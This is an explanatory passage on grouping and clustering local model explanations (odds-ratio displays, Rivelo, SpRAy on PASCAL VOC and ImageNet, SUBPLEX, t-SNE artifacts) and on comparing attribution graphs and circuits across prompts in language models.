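The team judged the model without diagnoses more useful because it could make predictions early, and staff who had studied its explanations would know which predictions to trust. They could start preparing a bed for a patient on furosemide, for example, but wait for the doctor's decision if the patient had only received a contrast agent. Removing diagnoses lowered accuracy from 0.88 to 0.68 overall, but the drugs-only model still scored 0.80 on patients with recorded medication. Krause and colleagues did not test whether either model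 would shorten waiting times, so their preference rests on a judgement about how the hospital would use them.

The argument about timing is strong, and later evidence supports it. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict deaths in hospital using only the diagnostic codes that staff finalise after a patient leaves. The models reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.98, and their most informative codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 92 published models that predicted something about a patient's current hospital stay, and found that 37 used such codes from the same stay.

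Ramadan and colleagues spotted the suspicious codes in ordinary lists of the most important features, so finding a leak does not require grouped explanations. Neither display shows when a piece of information becomes available, so someone has to know how the hospital records it.

Studying the groups also taught the team about the hospital. In several cases, doctors had sent patients home with drugs that the doctor on the team considered a sign of a serious condition. The model's mistakes on these patients may have pointed to a problem with their care.

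### Rivelo

*Interpreting Black-Box Classifiers Using Instance-Level Visual Explanations* (Tamagnini, Krause and colleagues, 2017) presents a related interface called Rivelo. It first lists single features, ranked by how many explanations contain them. When the user selects a feature, Rivelo shows every explanation that includes it, with a small coloured cell for each instance and a cross on each wrong prediction. The user can then open the original text.

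They tried it on a random forest that classified 4,356 Yelp reviews of doctors as positive or negative. One of the most common words in explanations of positive predictions was "Dr.", which seems neutral. The reviews showed that people tended to write "Dr." and a name when they were pleased, but "the doctor" when they were complaining. "Call" indicated a negative review because many people described phoning the office and getting poor help. The reviews misclassified because of "great" included sarcastic ones and some that said "not great", which suggested that the classifier needed to detect negation.

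Unlike the hospital software, Rivelo leaves out explanations of more than five words, so it explained only 76.5% of the reviews. The other reviews may be the ones the model handles in the most complicated ways. A user who sees only short explanations could therefore think the model is simpler than it is.

In *Visual Analytics for Machine Learning*, Tamagnini (2017) had 14 graduate students use Rivelo for 20 minutes each. Some found that the software that prepared the text had shortened "careless" to "care", which the model treated as positive. The use case had not mentioned this fault. Others noticed that the model made many mistakes when the explanation was only "desk", but none when it was "rude" and "desk". The study had no comparison group, so it shows that people can find faults using Rivelo, but not that they find more than they would by reading misclassified reviews. Krause, Perer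 and Bertini ran a controlled study of aggregated explanations in 2018.

### When the groups break down

Removing a feature has a clear meaning only if the feature is either present or absent, like a drug a patient takes or a word in a document. *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (2026) applies the same idea to recommender systems by looking for past choices whose removal from a group's history would make a recommendation disappear. But a patient always has some blood pressure, so the algorithm would have to replace that value with another, and the result may depend on which one.

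Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always find a part of an instance whose replacement is certain to change the prediction, whatever the new values. In their example, on a freezing day, the model suggests the cinema to a friend who likes reading. It would suggest the beach if the day were hot, but still the cinema if it were mild. Changing the friend's favourite activity, with or without the weather, does not guarantee a different suggestion either.

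The data also needs to be sparse, meaning that each instance has only a few of the possible features. Otherwise the search becomes very slow. The features also have to mean something to the reader, which rules out individual pixels of an image.

The hospital software handles only two classes. With more classes, removing the same drug might change one patient's prediction from intensive care to an ordinary ward and another's from an ordinary ward to home. A single row for both patients would be hard to interpret.

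Long explanations cause a different problem because they rarely match exactly. In Martens and Provost's study of adult web pages, the shortest explanation for a linear model had 15 words on average, and the search found about 12 equally short alternatives for each page. Two explanations of the same page differed only in whether they included "enter" or "erotica". If two similar pages received these explanations, exact matching would put them in separate groups. The random removals in the hospital algorithm could even separate two patients with identical records.

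Tamagnini reports that explanations with only one instance were common in Rivelo and made the grouping less effective. Krause and colleagues hid groups of fewer than about 20 patients when they looked for strong or weak signals. This makes the display readable but also hides any unusual model behaviour spread over many small groups. Clustering similar explanations can bring near matches together, but the resulting groups are harder to define.

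The remaining difficulty is that one explanation can cover opposite predictions, as sodium chloride did. Krause and colleagues merged these cases on purpose so that users would notice them. They acknowledge that merging can distort the odds ratio if one prediction is more reliable than the other, but say it did not in their study because the two were about equally reliable.

The distortion can occur even when the predictions in a group are equally reliable. Suppose 100 patients share an explanation in a hospital that admits 27% of all patients. The model correctly predicts which 27 will be admitted and which 73 will go home. The group has the same admission rate as the hospital, so its odds ratio is 1. The software would draw it in red and put it at the top of the list of uncertain explanations, although the model had made no mistakes. Giving each prediction its own row would solve this.

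## Clustering heatmaps and attributions to find decision strategies

Two photographs almost never produce identical heatmaps, so an analyst can group heatmaps by similarity rather than by exact match. If a fifth of a classifier's heatmaps for "horse" are brightest in the bottom left corner, those predictions probably depend on the same cue, and examining a few images from the group may be enough to identify it.

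### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to find such groups. It first computes a heatmap for every image of a class, then shrinks the heatmaps to the same size, usually 20 by 20 squares, by adding up the relevance inside each square. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.

SpRAy then builds a graph in which each point is a heatmap. It links every heatmap to the $k$ heatmaps most similar to it, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of images, or about six for 300 images. Let $w_{ij}=1$ if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if they do not. If $W$ is the table of these values and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's number of links, the graph's *Laplacian* is

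$$L=D-W.$$

The Laplacian is useful because its eigenvalues show how many separate pieces the graph has. An eigenvalue is a number $\lambda$ for which $Lv=\lambda v$, where $v$ is a list with one number for each heatmap, not all zero. For any such list,

$$v^{\top}Lv=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2.$$

This sum is zero only if linked heatmaps have the same number. In a connected graph, every heatmap must then have the same number, so there is only one zero eigenvalue. If the graph has two unconnected pieces, each piece can have its own number, and there are two zero eigenvalues.

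Suppose three heatmaps highlight a rider and three highlight a watermark, and each is linked to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. If one of the watermark heatmaps also highlights a rider and gains a link to one rider heatmap, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. All six heatmaps are now connected, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still suggests two groups. This jump is called the *eigengap*, and the number of eigenvalues before it is the suggested number of clusters.

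The lists $v$ that belong to the small eigenvalues, called eigenvectors, show which heatmaps go together. For the eigenvalue 0.44, the list is proportional to 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1, so the signs of its entries separate the riders from the watermarks. For more than two clusters, SpRAy uses several eigenvectors as coordinates and applies an ordinary clustering method. In practice, it also rescales the Laplacian so that analysts can compare classes with different numbers of images.

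In an optional last step, the analyst uses a method called t-SNE to plot the heatmaps as points on a two-dimensional map, with similar heatmaps close together, and then opens examples from each cluster.

### Source tags on horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare models. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the textures in different parts of an image and applies a linear model to the summary. Their scores for "horse" were almost equal, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

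The network's heatmaps formed a single group, but those of the Fisher vector model had four:

- the horse and its rider
- a source tag in upright photographs
- a source tag in wide photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition

The source tag was a line of text near the bottom of about a fifth of the horse photographs, many of which came from the same website. Clustering the photographs themselves grouped them by scene and colour, so it did not reveal the tag.

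To test whether the Fisher vector model depended on the tag, the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The model no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's prediction hardly changed. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the Fisher vector model changed its label to "horse". This is strong evidence of Clever Hans behaviour, because only the tag had changed.

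The hurdles show why it helps to cluster explanations instead of comparing accuracy between groups of images. Both models recognised horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles, so comparing accuracy would suggest that both used the hurdles. The heatmaps showed that only the Fisher vector model did. The neural network focused on the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees.

However, the researchers had already found the source tag by looking at individual heatmaps, so the horse example shows only that SpRAy can recover a known problem.

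### Padding around aeroplanes

SpRAy revealed a problem in the neural network's predictions of "aeroplane" that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The gaps between the eigenvalues for aeroplanes were unusually large, and one small cluster contained heatmaps that were bright along the top and bottom edges.

The researchers had added these edges because the network needed square inputs. They filled the space above and below wide photographs by repeating the border pixels, which usually produced plain blue strips when the photograph showed an aeroplane in flight. The network had learned to use these strips as evidence of an aeroplane.

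Lapuschkin and colleagues checked this by making the images square in other ways. They reflected the image at its edges, cropped it, or filled the extra space with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. On average, every alternative lowered the aeroplane score for photographs of aeroplanes, with noise lowering it most and sky blue least. In photographs of other things, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the score, and they raised it more when placed above and below the picture than at the sides. This fits the idea that the network associated the strips with sky.

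The network used the padding as a supporting cue but still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, so it depended less on the padding than the Fisher vector model did on the tag.

SpRAy also drew attention to boats, because the Fisher vector model's eigenvalues showed clearer signs of separate groups for boats than for any other class except horses. In one or two loosely attached clusters, the boat heatmaps were bright on the water around and below the boats. The model often counted the boats themselves as evidence against the label, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". It relied on water in almost every boat photograph, not only those in the small clusters. A cue that nearly all instances share may not form its own cluster, so it is important to inspect the largest group too.

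Clustering can also separate the stages of a strategy over time. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran SpRAy on recordings of neural networks playing two Atari games. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks down a wall with a ball, one cluster covered the early game and another covered the period after the network tunnelled through the wall. In *Video Pinball*, the clusters separated a phase in which the network moved the ball four times over one target from one in which it bounced the ball repeatedly over another. It did this by nudging the table without using the flippers, and a real machine would probably have stopped the game for tilting.

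### Ranking a thousand classes

Reading the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye is practical, but ImageNet has 1,000. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore gave each class a score for how clearly its heatmaps separate into clusters. They used the eigenvectors as coordinates $x_i$ and compared the spread between clusters with the spread within them:

$$S^{(b)}=\sum_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^{\top},\qquad S^{(w)}=\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^{\top}.$$

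Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$ and $\mu$ is the centre of all the points. In one dimension, the clusters {0, 1} and {9, 10} have a spread of 40.5 between them and 1 within them. For {0, 4} and {6, 10}, the spreads are 18 and 16, so these clusters are much less distinct. The final score, $\tau$, is an average over several ways of clustering the same class.

The researchers first tried this on handwritten digits. For each digit from 0 to 9, they coloured 20% of its images and trained a network. They then coloured every test image to measure how much the network relied on the colour. Six of the ten digits had a high $\tau$, and for five of them the network's accuracy on the coloured images fell below 30%. The sixth, the digit 1, had a high $\tau$ although the colour caused comparatively little confusion. The network often mistook coloured images for an 8 when that was the digit coloured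 in training, but $\tau$ was close to zero. SpRAy therefore found most of the planted cues and missed at least one.

For ImageNet, the researchers examined the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, and judged by eye whether each contained a suspicious cue. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good predictor of such a cue. In the other two sets, the ranking was little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained suspicious cues. The scores are therefore useful for finding classes to inspect, but inspecting only the high-scoring ones would miss some suspicious cues.

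Some clusters pointed to cues that a classifier should not use. One cluster for "garbage truck" had the same watermark in every image, and one for "stole" showed the garment on mannequins, with high relevance on the mannequins' heads. In the "carton" class, some images had Chinese characters across the middle and others had a watermark in the corner.

But a distinct cluster can be harmless, so a person had to decide which ones were suspicious. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters were ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third consisted of men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not be enough to identify them.

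The cue behind a suspicious cluster may also have little effect on predictions. Anders and colleagues added several of the cues to every image in a test set. A jigsaw pattern caused a network's accuracy to collapse. The watermark from the garbage trucks was bright in the heatmaps but made only a slight difference, less than they had expected. Inserting a cue into new images, as with the tag and the car, is the way to find out how much it affects predictions.

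The study also gives a reason to use explanations instead of looking for unusual patterns of activity inside the network. The researchers added a small grey patch to 25% of the aeroplane images in another dataset and tried to find those images by their unusual activity. The method did barely better than chance. It worked perfectly when they added the patch to images of other things and labelled them "airplane", because with no aeroplane in the image, only the patch supported the label. They did not run SpRAy on the same images, so the experiment doesn't show how much better it would do.

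### Brain scans with the skull removed

In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) used the same tools to study the effect of *skull-stripping*, a routine step that erases everything outside the brain from a scan. They trained networks to distinguish 990 brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from 990 scans of healthy people of similar age and sex.

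Skull-stripping raised the average accuracy from 71.1% to 81.6%. The researchers then turned the scans into black-and-white shapes using three different brightness thresholds, and the skull-stripped shapes still gave accuracies of 78.1%, 79.6% and 81.6%. The networks therefore needed little or none of the texture inside the brain. The average heatmaps were brightest along the edge of the tissue, which skull-stripping makes much sharper.

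Tinauer and colleagues also clustered the heatmaps, but they relied mainly on these accuracies and the averages for their argument. Clustering suits this problem poorly because skull-stripping changes every scan and the sharp edge may not form a separate group. Retraining the networks on scans prepared in different ways was a more direct test.

They call the result a Clever Hans effect. That label is less convincing here than for the horses, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and doctors already use brain volume as a sign of it, so the outline contains real medical information. One of the black-and-white versions also reached 78.0% without skull-stripping. Still, the study does show that the networks learned something simpler than the subtle tissue changes a researcher might have hoped to discover.

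### Grouping by concept instead of position

SpRAy split photographs with the same source tag into two clusters, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones, because a heatmap records where the relevance is and the tag's position differed between the two formats. If two heatmaps each have all their relevance in one square, but in different squares, the distance between them is $\sqrt2$ whether both squares contain a tag or one contains a tag and the other a rider.

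Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) makes it possible to group images by what the relevant part shows. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the method. Each layer of an image network has many *channels*, and each channel responds to a certain pattern wherever it appears in the image. CRP traces relevance backwards as usual, but only through chosen channels. This produces a separate heatmap for each concept, such as a mouth or a watermark.

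To compare images, an analyst can add up the relevance in each channel over all positions $p$:

$$R_c(x)=\sum_p R_{c,p}(x).$$

If a network had one channel for tags and one for riders, the photograph with a rider would have the values (0, 1). Both photographs with tags would have the values (1, 0), so they would fall into the same cluster.

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* derives its prototypes, such as the buckets with "cat" concepts, from lists of this kind. The method describes the lists for each class as a mixture of several bell-shaped clouds. The prototype for each cloud is the image closest to its centre. A new prediction far from every cloud is unusual for its class, even if the network is confident about it.

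Summing over positions discards information about location. The padding around the aeroplanes was suspicious because it was at the edge of the image. A channel that responds to plain blue would react in the same way to padding and to real sky, so the method might group them together. Channels also have no names, and one channel can respond to several unrelated patterns, so someone has to look at example images and decide what each channel represents.

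### Testing SpRAy against known groups

Delzer and Bender measured how many of the affected images SpRAy finds, which the horse and aeroplane examples do not show. They used datasets in which they already knew which images were affected. For most of these datasets, they chose 1,000 images from two classes so that a misleading cue matched the class 98% of the time. In the faces dataset, for example, most smiling people had a bold watermark and most others had a faint one. This left two rare groups of ten images each, in which the cue pointed to the wrong class.

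They trained a network on each dataset, computed attributions with CRP and tried to recover the groups. The counts below follow from the group sizes and percentages they report:

| Dataset | Misleading cue | Class | Images placed in the rare group | Correctly placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Background brightness | Dark square | 10 | 10 |
| Squares | Background brightness | Bright square | 11 | 9 |
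| Faces | Boldness of watermark | Not smiling | 30 | 6 |
| Faces | Boldness of watermark | Smiling | 12 | 7 |
| Tissue samples | Colour tint from the hospital | Healthy | No usable result | – |
| Tissue samples | Colour tint from the hospital | Cancer | 11 | 8 |
| Faces | Sex | Not blond | No usable result | – |
| Faces | Sex | Blond | No usable result | – |

SpRAy worked almost perfectly for the artificial squares. For people who were not smiling, it found six of the ten rare images but grouped them with 24 others, so only 20% of the group was correct. It could not separate men from women at all in the hair-colour task. Gender is also the most complicated cue, since it combines beards, hairstyles, make-up and face shape.

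Delzer and Bender repeated the test with only one rare group in each dataset. SpRAy again did well on the squares and found nine of the ten rare tissue samples, but failed on both sets of faces. They also used a real dataset of ovarian follicles, where a follicle's size was a misleading cue for its stage of development. Between 63% and 97% of the images in each of the four groups were correct.

The failure with watermarks is surprising because SpRAy's original success was finding a similar mark, the source tag on horse photographs. But that tag was either present or absent, and a fifth of the photographs had it. Here every face had a watermark that varied only in boldness, and the rare groups made up 2% of their classes. Ten faces may also differ too much from one another to form a visible group.

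Even these results needed a lot of human help. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional maps. They tried many settings, and the best layer of the network varied between datasets. Clear heatmaps did not always lead to good clusters. Delzer and Bender also knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have repeated their results.

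Some of SpRAy's failures in this test might still be useful to someone searching for unknown problems. In the tissue samples, it grouped images by a black bar that happened to appear only in the healthy class. In the hair-colour task, it often grouped faces by background colour. These groupings counted as failures because they were not based on the planted cue, but the bar and the background colour may have been real shortcuts. The study did not test whether the networks relied on them.

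Errors in SpRAy's groups matter if developers use those groups to repair a model. One repair method raised the network's average accuracy across the four groups of smiling and unsmiling faces from 51.3% to 68.7% with the correct labels, but only to 57.0% with labels from SpRAy. Another method did slightly better with SpRAy's labels than with the correct ones, but this was probably chance, because the researchers had only two images from each rare group for choosing settings.

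### Clustering attributions for tables

One advantage of clustering tables rather than images is that each column always stands for the same feature. The attributions for a loan applicant already form a list of numbers, and two applicants with similar lists received their predictions for similar reasons.

Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2018) built *SUBPLEX*, a system for exploring such groups, with a finance company that used models for credit scoring. The company's developers wanted to know whether the model used different features for different customers, and what it relied on after they removed a dominant feature. They also added random features to see which customers' predictions these affected.

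SUBPLEX works in two steps. It first shortens the lists of attributions with principal component analysis, which looks for the few combinations of features that vary most. It then applies *k-means*, which chooses $k$ centres and assigns each instance to the nearest one so as to make the total squared distance small:

$$\sum_{c=1}^{k}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert a_i-\mu_c\rVert^2.$$

Here $a_i$ is the shortened list for instance $i$ and $\mu_c$ is the centre of its cluster. The user can merge or split the clusters. Bar charts show each feature's average attribution in every cluster.

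Chan and colleagues tested the shortening step on 10,000 artificial instances. The model used feature A for half of them and feature B for the rest, and they computed the attributions with LIME. They then added between 1,000 and 10,000 columns of random numbers. Clustering the full lists became slow and inaccurate, but clustering the shortened lists still recovered the two halves.

This was an easy test because each strategy covered half of the data. Principal component analysis keeps what varies most, and a rare strategy adds little variation. A feature that contributes 1 to half of the predictions and 0 to the rest has a variance of 0.25, but if it contributes 1 to only 1% of them, its variance falls to about 0.01. The random columns in the test had a variance of about 0.02, so the method could discard the rare strategy and keep the noise.

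Clustering by distance can also group predictions by the strength of their attributions when the analyst wants to group them by the features they depend on. Suppose one applicant has attributions of 0.1 for income and 0 for savings, another has 0.4 and 0, and a third has 0 and 0.1. The first two predictions depend only on income, but they are 0.3 apart, while the first and third are only 0.14 apart. Scaling each applicant's attributions to the same overall size would put the first two together, but it would also make a weak influence look as important as a strong one.

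Some of the same researchers later built MELODY, which uses information theory to summarise a table of local explanations. It groups the features as well as the instances, which is useful when the table has many columns. For example, a model might give equal weight to "hockey" and "goal" in two newsgroup posts, and to "church" and "prayer" in two others. Knowing which post a weight belongs to then gives one bit of information about the word, namely which pair it comes from. Merging the posts and words into a sports group and a religion group keeps that whole bit, while putting one post of each kind in every group would lose it. A good summary makes the table as small as possible while losing little of this information.

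### Clusters that exist only on the map

Most people see the clusters on a two-dimensional map, and these maps can mislead. t-SNE gives each pair of instances a number $p_{ij}$, which is high if they are close neighbours in the original data. It calculates a similar number $q_{ij}$ from their positions on the map, and then moves the points to minimise

$$\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

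Pairs with a high $p_{ij}$ dominate this sum, so t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but preserves the distances between groups much less reliably. A wide gap on the map therefore does not mean that two groups are very different. The size of a group on the map is also unreliable, because t-SNE adjusts to the local density and draws tight and loose groups at similar sizes.

t-SNE's *perplexity* setting controls roughly how many neighbours each point has. If it is very low, t-SNE can make chance clumps look like separate clusters, even in data that has none. UMAP, another popular method, also starts from each point's nearest neighbours and can split a continuous group.

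Delzer and Bender saw this happen with the squares, where the data they plotted had two groups, one with light backgrounds and one with dark. UMAP separated the groups clearly but also broke the larger one into several pieces. Someone who did not know the right answer might have counted each piece as a strategy. t-SNE usually drew a smoother shape, with the images arranged by brightness and no sharp boundary between the groups. Delzer and Bender found that comparing several maps from both methods was most reliable.

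The way an analyst prepares the data can also make a map exaggerate clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues drew their maps from the same links that SpRAy used for clustering. They set the distance between two heatmaps to $1/(w_{ij}+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, linked heatmaps are about 1 apart and all others are 100 apart, including pairs that only just missed being neighbours. Separation between clusters on such a map is therefore not independent evidence that they are real.

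SUBPLEX goes further by using the cluster labels to draw its map. It pulls instances towards reference points from their own cluster and shrinks the distances between reference points in the same cluster by 30%. This makes the groups easier to see and select. But k-means always returns as many clusters as the user requests, and the map would separate them even if the boundaries were arbitrary.

The simplest way to check a cluster is to redraw the map with different random starting positions and settings. A group that appears at only one setting deserves little trust. Delzer and Bender got their best results with a perplexity between 10 and 70 for t-SNE and between 5 and 60 neighbours for UMAP.

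An analyst can also check the islands against the data used to make the map. If the eigenvalues have no clear gap, or if instances in different clusters are about as close as instances in the same cluster, the islands are probably artifacts of the method used to draw the map.

A stricter check is the line-up, which Goldstein and colleagues used for response curves. The analyst generates 19 artificial sets of attributions from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same averages and correlations as the real ones, and draws all 20 maps the same way. Islands on the real map mean little if the artificial maps have them too. If a colleague can pick out the real map, the data has some structure that a single cloud lacks, but that structure could be a curve or a few outliers instead of separate groups. The analyst therefore has to inspect the instances and, where possible, change the suspected cue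 and run the model again.

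## Language models: from single prompts to general claims

For a language model, an instance is a prompt or a *transcript*, the full record of a conversation or of an agent's work on a task. Researchers have tried to generalise from single instances in two ways. Some trace the model's internal computation for one prompt and then compare traces. Others study only the model's input and output text. Only the traces can provide evidence of how the model reached an answer, because two models with identical outputs may work differently inside.

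### Building a graph for one prompt

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In each layer, *attention* moves information between tokens, and then a block of neurons called an MLP processes the information at each token. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the MLPs using units that more often correspond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They call these units features, but the units are internal to the model, unlike the input features of a loan record.

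For an 18-layer model, an imitation with 10 million internal features predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the imitation by adding an error term wherever it deviates from the original and copying the original's attention. The corrected imitation gives exactly the same output as the original, but only for that prompt.

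An *attribution graph* is a drawing of this corrected calculation. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active internal features, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. The arrow from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is how strongly it feeds into $t$. Because attention is fixed, the arrows into an internal feature add up to its total input.

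Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. The method ignores the arrows' signs and scales them so that those entering each node sum to 1. It then multiplies the weights along every path to the output and adds up the paths. If $A$ now stands for the table of scaled weights, the total influence of each node on every other is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

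Suppose "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a Texas feature and 40% directly from the token "Dallas", and the Texas feature gets 90% of its input from "Dallas" and 10% from an error term. The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is $0.4+0.6\times0.9=0.94$, and the error term's influence is 0.06, so pruning would delete the error term first.

Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers a measure of the graph's completeness by about 20%. A researcher then manually groups nodes with similar roles into *supernodes*, which can take one or two hours per graph.

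### Testing the graph by intervention

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also had a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

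This graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested the graph's account on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". These results are strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step for this prompt.

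Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. This figure is a rough judgement about one model, not a measured success rate.

Some failures occur because the graphs copy the model's attention without explaining it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to text after "(B)", but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The graphs also leave out inactive features, so they can miss cases where a model gives an answer because something suppressed a feature that would have prevented it.

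Across many pairs of internal features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature on the later one. The graph's predictions were much less accurate many layers after an intervention, so a graph is more reliable for nearby steps than for long chains.

### Why weights for all prompts are harder to read

The imitation also has fixed weights between its internal features, which are the same for every prompt. Reading these weights doesn't require combining graphs, but it can give a misleading global explanation. Millions of features share the same channels, so two that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues call this *interference*. When they listed the strongest connections to a feature for naming a game, many had no clear relation to games.

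One remedy is to multiply each weight $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how often its two features are active together:

$$V^{\text{adj}}_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb E[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activities of the earlier and later features, and $\mathbb E$ is an average over many texts. If the features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. This adjustment made the list for games much easier to interpret, but it also hides a feature that keeps another inactive, because the two are rarely active together. The fixed weights also leave out effects that travel through attention.

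Restricting the population works better. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features active on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, most connections made sense. For example, a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 fed into one for results ending in 5. Other features estimated the approximate size of the sum, so the model combined several partial answers.

Matching features between prompts is also difficult. The researchers found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", but no internal feature was active for all twelve. Before anyone can count how often a step recurs, they have to decide which features represent the same step.

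### Finding the same step in many prompts

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the graphs available for models with public weights, and other researchers have since automated the grouping. *ADAG*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), groups neurons by what they do across a set of prompts. For each neuron and prompt, it records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed in turn to each likely output. Two neurons count as similar only if they match on both. The method averages this similarity over the prompts in which both neurons appear, then applies spectral clustering, which SpRAy applied to heatmaps.

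Arora and colleagues tested it on questions about state capitals with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 64 clusters, a number they chose by hand. For the Dallas question, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a cluster for naming capitals made the model answer "Texas". Most of the other clusters had little effect on their own, so a sensible label does not show that a cluster is important.

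In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a simpler method, in which a language model describes each internal feature from texts that activate it, then sorts the descriptions into supernodes. They tested it on Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions like the Dallas one, covering US states and other countries. The method found the intermediate place in 97 of the graphs. In two of the other three, the relevant features were present but the method missed them. Suppressing the supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. These results support a general claim about how Gemma answers such questions, which a single graph could not.

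But the researchers already knew which step to look for. They also labelled 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences and had a language model choose the ten most interesting. The researchers found two of those ten interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model being studied completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the prompt did not mention water. Since the researchers reviewed only those ten, they can't tell how many interesting graphs the filter missed. The labels were also too coarse to recover the known structure of addition.

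### When different graphs mean different mechanisms

Other researchers compare whole *circuits*, the parts of a model and the connections between them that produce a certain behaviour. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a circuit for each prompt with a method that, unlike attribution graphs, explains where the model directs its attention. Their prompts resembled "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They measured how much the circuits overlapped, then clustered them.

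For GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clusters, depending on which of the two names came first. For Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters based on the wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". A general claim about how language models solve this task would miss this difference between two small models. Franco and colleagues summarise each cluster by its most typical circuit, which is easier to interpret than an average because it comes from a real prompt.

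Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits found on one version of a task work on another. They scored each circuit by how much of the full model's performance it recovers, with 1 for all and 0 for none. In only 43 of 136 pairs of versions did each version's circuit work on the other. In 86 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other version, and in seven, neither did. In a task about which object is in which box, one circuit scored 0.93 when the question was about the first object, but 0.27 when it was about the eighth.

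A good score on a mixed dataset can hide such differences. When Rai and colleagues combined additions with questions about boxes, they found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the boxes, and contained parts of the separate circuits for both tasks. To avoid this, they clustered the prompts by their attributions before looking for circuits. The clustering separated different tasks completely. Within a task, it was clearly useful only for the seven pairs whose circuits had failed in both directions. In four of those, the clusters produced circuits that clearly worked on different versions. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random.

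Circuits with different connections can also work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found only for one group of tokens also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core set of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same kind of tokens also gave different circuits.

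The tests detected a difference in small models that really used two separate rules, so weak tests alone don't explain the negative result. A cluster of similar circuits is therefore only a hypothesis about a mechanism. Researchers can test it by running each cluster's circuit on the other clusters' prompts.

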